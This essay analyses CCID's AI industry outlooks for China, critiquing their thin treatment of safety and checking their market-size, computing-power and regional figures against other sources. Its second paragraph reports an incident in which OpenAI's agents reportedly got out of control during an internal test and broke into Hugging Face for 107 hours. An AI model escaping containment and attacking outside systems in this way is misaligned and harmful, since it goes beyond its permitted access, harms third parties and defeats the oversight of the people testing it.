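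The outlook for 2026 covers safety even less. CCID discussed invented facts as a fault that makes models less useful, and noted in half a sentence that work on protecting agents and on their ethics would continue. None of its recommendations is about safety, and neither is any of the ten sectors on its May list. MIIT's plan for manufacturing went further. It called for ways to detect deepfakes, protect training data and monitor risks, and for companies to share information about threats. It also proposed exploring identity checks and access controls for agents. CCID may have seen safety as a job for other bodies, since its outlook is about the industry, but it had covered the subject two years earlier, when agents were much less capable.

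The half-sentence on agents looks inadequate after events in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of control during an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted 107 hours, according to *2027年AI值得关注的五大趋势* (2026), an article by Liu Xia in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报). Liu wrote that such incidents meant that risks change when models begin to act on their own, not that AI had become malicious. Liu expected governments and companies to introduce stricter safety tests, better isolation during testing and clearer accountability.

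CAICT's *2026人工智能产业十大关键词报告* (2026), which sums up the year in ten keywords, includes the "frontier risks" of more capable models among the year's technical developments. CCID had not published its AI outlook for 2027 by early December 2026, so it could still do the same there.

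## How does CCID measure the industry, and do its numbers hold up?

CCID takes most of the figures in its AI outlooks from other organisations. Many are reasonable, though CCID has sometimes misdated them or used outdated ones. CCID bodies' own estimates vary widely. One figure for the size of the AI industry in 2025 is 337 billion yuan, and another, for a more broadly defined industry, is 4.77 trillion yuan. The least believable of these estimates is from December 2023 and covers generative AI alone.

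### The 14.4 trillion yuan market

On 14 December 2023, the state broadcaster CCTV reported CCID's estimate of the Chinese generative AI market that year. Asia Business Daily's *China's Generative AI Market Size Exceeds 14 Trillion Yuan This Year* reports that the market had reached 14.4 trillion yuan and that nearly 15% of Chinese companies had adopted the technology. Different versions appear in Jiang's *Chinese generative AI to account for a third of industry's economic value*, Cheng's *China's generative AI market to rise further* (2023) and Global Times' *China's generative AI market to exceed $1.4t in 2023* (2023).

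| Outlet or reporter | Who made the estimate | Market in 2023 | China's share of global value in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia Business Daily | The institute | 14.4 trillion yuan | 47% |
| Jiang | "CCID Group" | 10 trillion yuan | One third |
| Cheng | CCID Consulting | Over 10 trillion yuan | About 40% |
| Global Times | The institute | Over 10 trillion yuan | Over one third |

Rounding could explain "over 10 trillion", but not the differences between 47%, 40% and a third. All four put the global value in 2035 at about 90 trillion yuan, so China's share would be between 30 and 42 trillion. It is also unclear whether the ministry's researchers or the commercial company produced the estimate.

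China's GDP in 2023 was about 126 trillion yuan, so a generative AI market of 14.4 trillion yuan would have equalled 11% of it. The National Bureau of Statistics' *Value Added of China's Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025) put the value added of all the core digital industries at 14.1 trillion yuan in 2024. The comparison is slightly unfair, because value added excludes what companies pay for their inputs, while market size normally means sales. But 14.4 trillion is far too big even as a sales figure. CCID's later work implies that China's digital industries had revenue of about 35 trillion yuan in 2025, and generative AI can't have had sales equal to two-fifths of that two years earlier.

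*Scale of China's AI industry over 578b yuan in 2023* (Yan, 2024), published in June 2024, gives inconsistent figures from its description of a report launched at a technology fair in Tianjin. Yan put the whole core AI industry at 578.4 billion yuan in 2023 and, in the next sentence, put generative AI, which is only one part of that industry, at 14.4 trillion yuan, about 25 times as much. Yan named neither CCID nor the author of the Tianjin report.

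CCID's other publications don't support the estimate either. Fan (2024) reported in *China AI industry to see scale reach over $240b* that CCID Consulting, a month after the broadcast, forecast that the entire Chinese AI industry would reach 1.73 trillion yuan by 2035. That is about an eighth of what generative AI alone had supposedly already earned. In its slides of April 2025, CCID used a market research firm's figure of 16.5 billion yuan for the Chinese large-model market in 2024. The 2023 estimate is almost 900 times as large.

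None of the four articles from December 2023 defines the market. Trillions is probably the intended unit, since the forecast for 2035 is also in the tens of trillions. A slip is still possible, because Chinese writers count large sums in 亿 (hundreds of millions) and 万亿 (trillions), and writing 万亿 instead of 亿 multiplies a number by 10,000. In that case, the true figure would be 1.44 billion yuan.

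A better explanation is that CCID was not measuring sales. Asia Business Daily gave the global forecast for 2035 as $12.5 trillion, which equals 90 trillion yuan at 7.2 yuan to the dollar. At the same rate, 14.4 trillion yuan is exactly $2 trillion. Global Times quoted an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI could bring China a further $2 trillion in economic benefits every year. Someone may have converted an estimate like McKinsey's, of potential benefits to the whole economy, into yuan and called it the present market. The match may be a coincidence, but this would explain why the 2035 forecast refers to "economic value" and why growth between the two dates is only 6–9% a year, when CCID expected adoption to rise from 15% of companies to 85%.

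The adoption figures are also inconsistent. Jiang reported that retail and telecoms led with 13% and 10%, followed by health care with 7% and manufacturing with 5%. All four are below the overall rate of 15%, so some other industries must have been above it, which means these four were not the leaders. The coverage doesn't give the number of companies surveyed or say what counted as adoption. A company with one employee using a chatbot might have qualified, as might a bank rebuilding its customer service.

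### Where "over 900 billion" comes from

CCID's outlook for 2026 cited MIIT as saying the industry was worth over 900 billion yuan as of September 2025, but that was CAICT's figure for the whole of 2024. TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, reported the breakdown: 309.9 billion yuan from infrastructure, 31.5 billion from models and software frameworks, and 566.5 billion from applications. The September 2025 date came from CAICT's count of AI companies, which had passed 5,300. CCID gave both numbers in one sentence under that date, though the ministry may have combined them first.

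The error is easy to miss and makes the industry's growth look faster than it was. CAICT later estimated that the industry exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. Anyone who takes 900 billion as the figure for September would think the industry had grown by a third in three months, when it actually grew by 40% over a year.

CAICT's figures are at least consistent with each other. *中国信通院：2025年中国人工智能产业规模超1.2万亿元 同比增40%* (许, 2026) reports that revenue in 2025 grew 59% in infrastructure, 189% in models and frameworks, and 22% in applications. Applying those rates to the 2024 figures gives a total of 1.27 trillion yuan, 40% more than in 2024.

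By this count, China's AI industry reached three times the 2017 plan's 2025 target of 400 billion yuan and passed the 2030 target of 1 trillion five years early. But over half of CAICT's total comes from applications. TechNode attributed that layer's growth in 2024 to AI phones, computers and connected cars, which people would mostly buy even without the AI. A stricter count that includes only infrastructure and models comes to about 580 billion yuan in 2025, so China still met that year's target, but by a much smaller margin.

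Other official figures are hard to reconcile with CAICT's:

- Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025) put the city's core AI industry at nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024 and called it half the national total. That implies about 700 billion for the country.
- Beijing Municipal Government's *2026 Forbes China AI Tech Enterprise Top 50 Selection* (2026) put the national industry at over 680 billion yuan in 2025. Together, the city's two notices suggest that the industry stopped growing in a year when CAICT saw it grow by 40%.
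- The national planning agency put "AI-related" industry at over 1 trillion yuan in 2025 and expected growth of more than 30% in 2026, according to 朱 and 张 (2026), in *我国人工智能相关产业今年增速将超30%*. The agency almost certainly meant the AI industry itself, but someone who took the term literally would compare its figure with the 2017 plan's target of 5 trillion for related industries and conclude that China had missed it by a wide margin.

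吴 (2026) reported in November, in *今年上半年 我国人工智能核心产业规模预计超7500亿元*, that MIIT's latest figure is over 750 billion yuan for the first half of 2026. The industry would need about 900 billion yuan in the second half for its 2026 total to be 30% above CAICT's total for 2025.

The company counts raise similar questions. CAICT counted over 5,300 AI companies in September 2025 and over 6,600 in June 2026, a rise of about a quarter in nine months. It put China's share of the world total at about 15% both times, so the number abroad must have risen about as fast. The growth could be real, or CAICT may have begun to count more kinds of company. According to China Daily, CAICT has led the drafting of two standards, one defining the AI sector and the other for deciding which companies belong to it. The standards should make later figures easier to compare with one another, though perhaps not with earlier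 ones.

### CCID's own method

In April 2026 CCID's smart economy research group explained how it made its own estimate. The group used official statistical classifications to select 91 industry categories in 12 fields, covering smart product manufacturing and smart technology services. It graded each field's "intelligence" as high, medium-high, medium, medium-low or low, and counted a larger share of revenue from fields with higher grades.

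Suppose an industry sells goods worth 1 trillion yuan and its grade has a weight of 0.2, so it adds 200 billion yuan to the total. If the researchers later decide that its products have become smarter and raise the weight to 0.4, its contribution doubles even though its sales haven't changed. The group's article doesn't give the weights or indicate whether they stayed the same from year to year.

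By this method, the core industries of the "smart economy" had revenue of 2.0 trillion yuan in 2023 and 4.77 trillion in 2025. Two-thirds of the 2025 figure came from manufacturing. The group forecast 12.6 trillion for 2030 and 29.6 trillion for 2035, when these industries would bring in nearly half of all digital industry revenue.

Measuring how far AI has spread through manufacturing is reasonable, and a broad measure will give a large number. The group also acknowledged that most of the value still came from older, rule-based algorithms, and that companies had not yet found a way to make money from large models and agents at scale. But press coverage of the estimate left out much of this. *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030* (Ma, 2026) used "AI core industry" for what the group had called the core industries of the smart economy. That term is almost the same as CAICT's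 name for its own, much smaller total.

| Estimate of the industry in 2025 | Yuan | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CCID forecast, quoted by Asia Business Daily in 2023 | 337 billion | AI industry |
| Beijing Municipal Government | Over 680 billion | Core AI industry |
| National planning agency | Over 1 trillion | "AI-related" industry |
| CAICT | Over 1.2 trillion | AI industry |
| CCID's smart economy group | 4.77 trillion | Core industries of the smart economy |

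Xinhua's *China's core AI industry to top 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025) called CAICT's total the "core" industry too, so the word doesn't identify which number is meant. Even CCID's broadest measure gives only 2.0 trillion yuan for 2023, a seventh of what CCID had reportedly estimated for generative AI alone.

### Borrowed forecasts

The outlook for 2026 has no growth forecast of CCID's own. It quotes three market research firms instead:

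| Firm | Growth a year | Period | Size after five years, as a multiple of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRFR | 30.6% | 2025–2035 | 3.8 |
| Statista | 41.8% | 2025–2031 | 5.7 |
| Grand View Research | 47.1% | 2025–2030 | 6.9 |

CCID presented these forecasts as evidence that several firms were optimistic. They are, but they disagree about how much the market will grow by 2030, and CCID did not say which forecast it believed or whether the firms were measuring the same market. Applied to CAICT's 1.27 trillion yuan, the lowest growth rate gives 4.8 trillion in 2030 and the highest gives 8.8 trillion. Three months later, CCID's smart economy group forecast that its own, broader set of industries would grow only 2.6 times by 2030. That set includes a lot of ordinary manufacturing, so slower growth is plausible. Still, it is odd that CCID used the more optimistic forecasts in the outlook that most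 people read.

CCID also took its warning about training data from the American research group Epoch AI. Besides the 2026 date for high-quality data, the outlook gave dates of 2030 to 2050 for running out of low-quality text and 2030 to 2060 for images. Epoch published those ranges in 2022, when it thought good text would probably run out before 2026. It replaced the forecast in 2024, a year and a half before CCID quoted it. In the new version, Epoch estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. It also dropped the sharp division between good and bad text, partly because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be good training material.

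### Computing power

The outlook put intelligent computing power, the Chinese term for computing capacity suited to AI, at 1,037.3 EFLOPS in 2025, citing IDC and the server maker Inspur. (One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second.) In September 2026, IDC put the 2026 figure at 2,576.5 EFLOPS, up 87.9% from 2025, which implies about 1,371 EFLOPS for 2025. That is almost a third more than CCID published in January. This time CCID's figure was too low, because demand from AI agents had made companies build faster than IDC expected. MIIT's figure for the first half of 2026, over 2,592 EFLOPS, is close to IDC's for the whole year.

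CCID also predicted, without giving a source, that intelligent computing power would exceed 35% of all Chinese computing power in 2026. A plan that MIIT and five other departments issued in October 2023 set the same percentage as a target for 2025. If CCID took the number from that plan, it was predicting that China would reach the government's target a year late.

Nobody can check the 35% by dividing one published figure by another. In January 2024, CCID Consulting forecast total Chinese computing power of over 360 EFLOPS in 2026, according to Fan. Thirty-five per cent of that is 126 EFLOPS, about a twentieth of IDC's figure for AI computing. The CCID and IDC figures probably count operations on numbers of different precision. AI chips are much faster with shorter, less precise numbers. For example, Nvidia's A100 can do 16 times as many operations a second in a 16-bit format as in ordinary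 32-bit arithmetic. An EFLOPS figure means little without its number format, which the outlook for 2026 did not state.

### Regions and rankings

Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Shandong together have over 80% of the Chinese AI industry by size, according to CAICT. CCID's slides of April 2025 covered the regions by listing local policies instead. They included six plans that provincial-level governments had issued in 2024:

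| Place | Month | Main uses of AI named in the slides |
|---|---|---|
| Shaanxi | May | Robots, drones and connected cars |
| Guangdong | May | Phones, computers and other devices; manufacturing, education and care of the elderly |
| Hunan | September | Manufacturing, media, government, finance, health care, transport and energy |
| Henan | October | Health care, education, research, industry, farming and tourism |
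| Shandong | December | Manufacturing, government, homes and the marine economy |
| Shanghai | December | Devices, science, self-driving cars and robots; finance, manufacturing and health care |

This shows what local officials want more than where the industry is. It leaves out Beijing and Zhejiang but includes Shaanxi, Hunan and Henan, which are all outside CAICT's top five. Some of the plans name so many industries that they hardly set priorities. The slides give no budgets or industry-size targets, whereas the 2020 outlook at least counted how many provinces set such targets.

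City rankings depend heavily on what the compiler measures. IDC's 2026 list for AI computing put Beijing first, Hangzhou second and Shenzhen third, ahead of Shanghai. IDC said cities now compete on models, the use of agents and robots, local industry and skilled workers, as well as the amount of computing power. It attributed Shenzhen's rise to the city's hardware suppliers, Tencent's spending and the rapid spread of agents there. A list based on computing capacity alone might rank the cities differently.

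CCID Consulting's city rankings and "top 100" lists of companies are only useful if the firm publishes the indicators and their weights and says which of the cities and companies are its clients.
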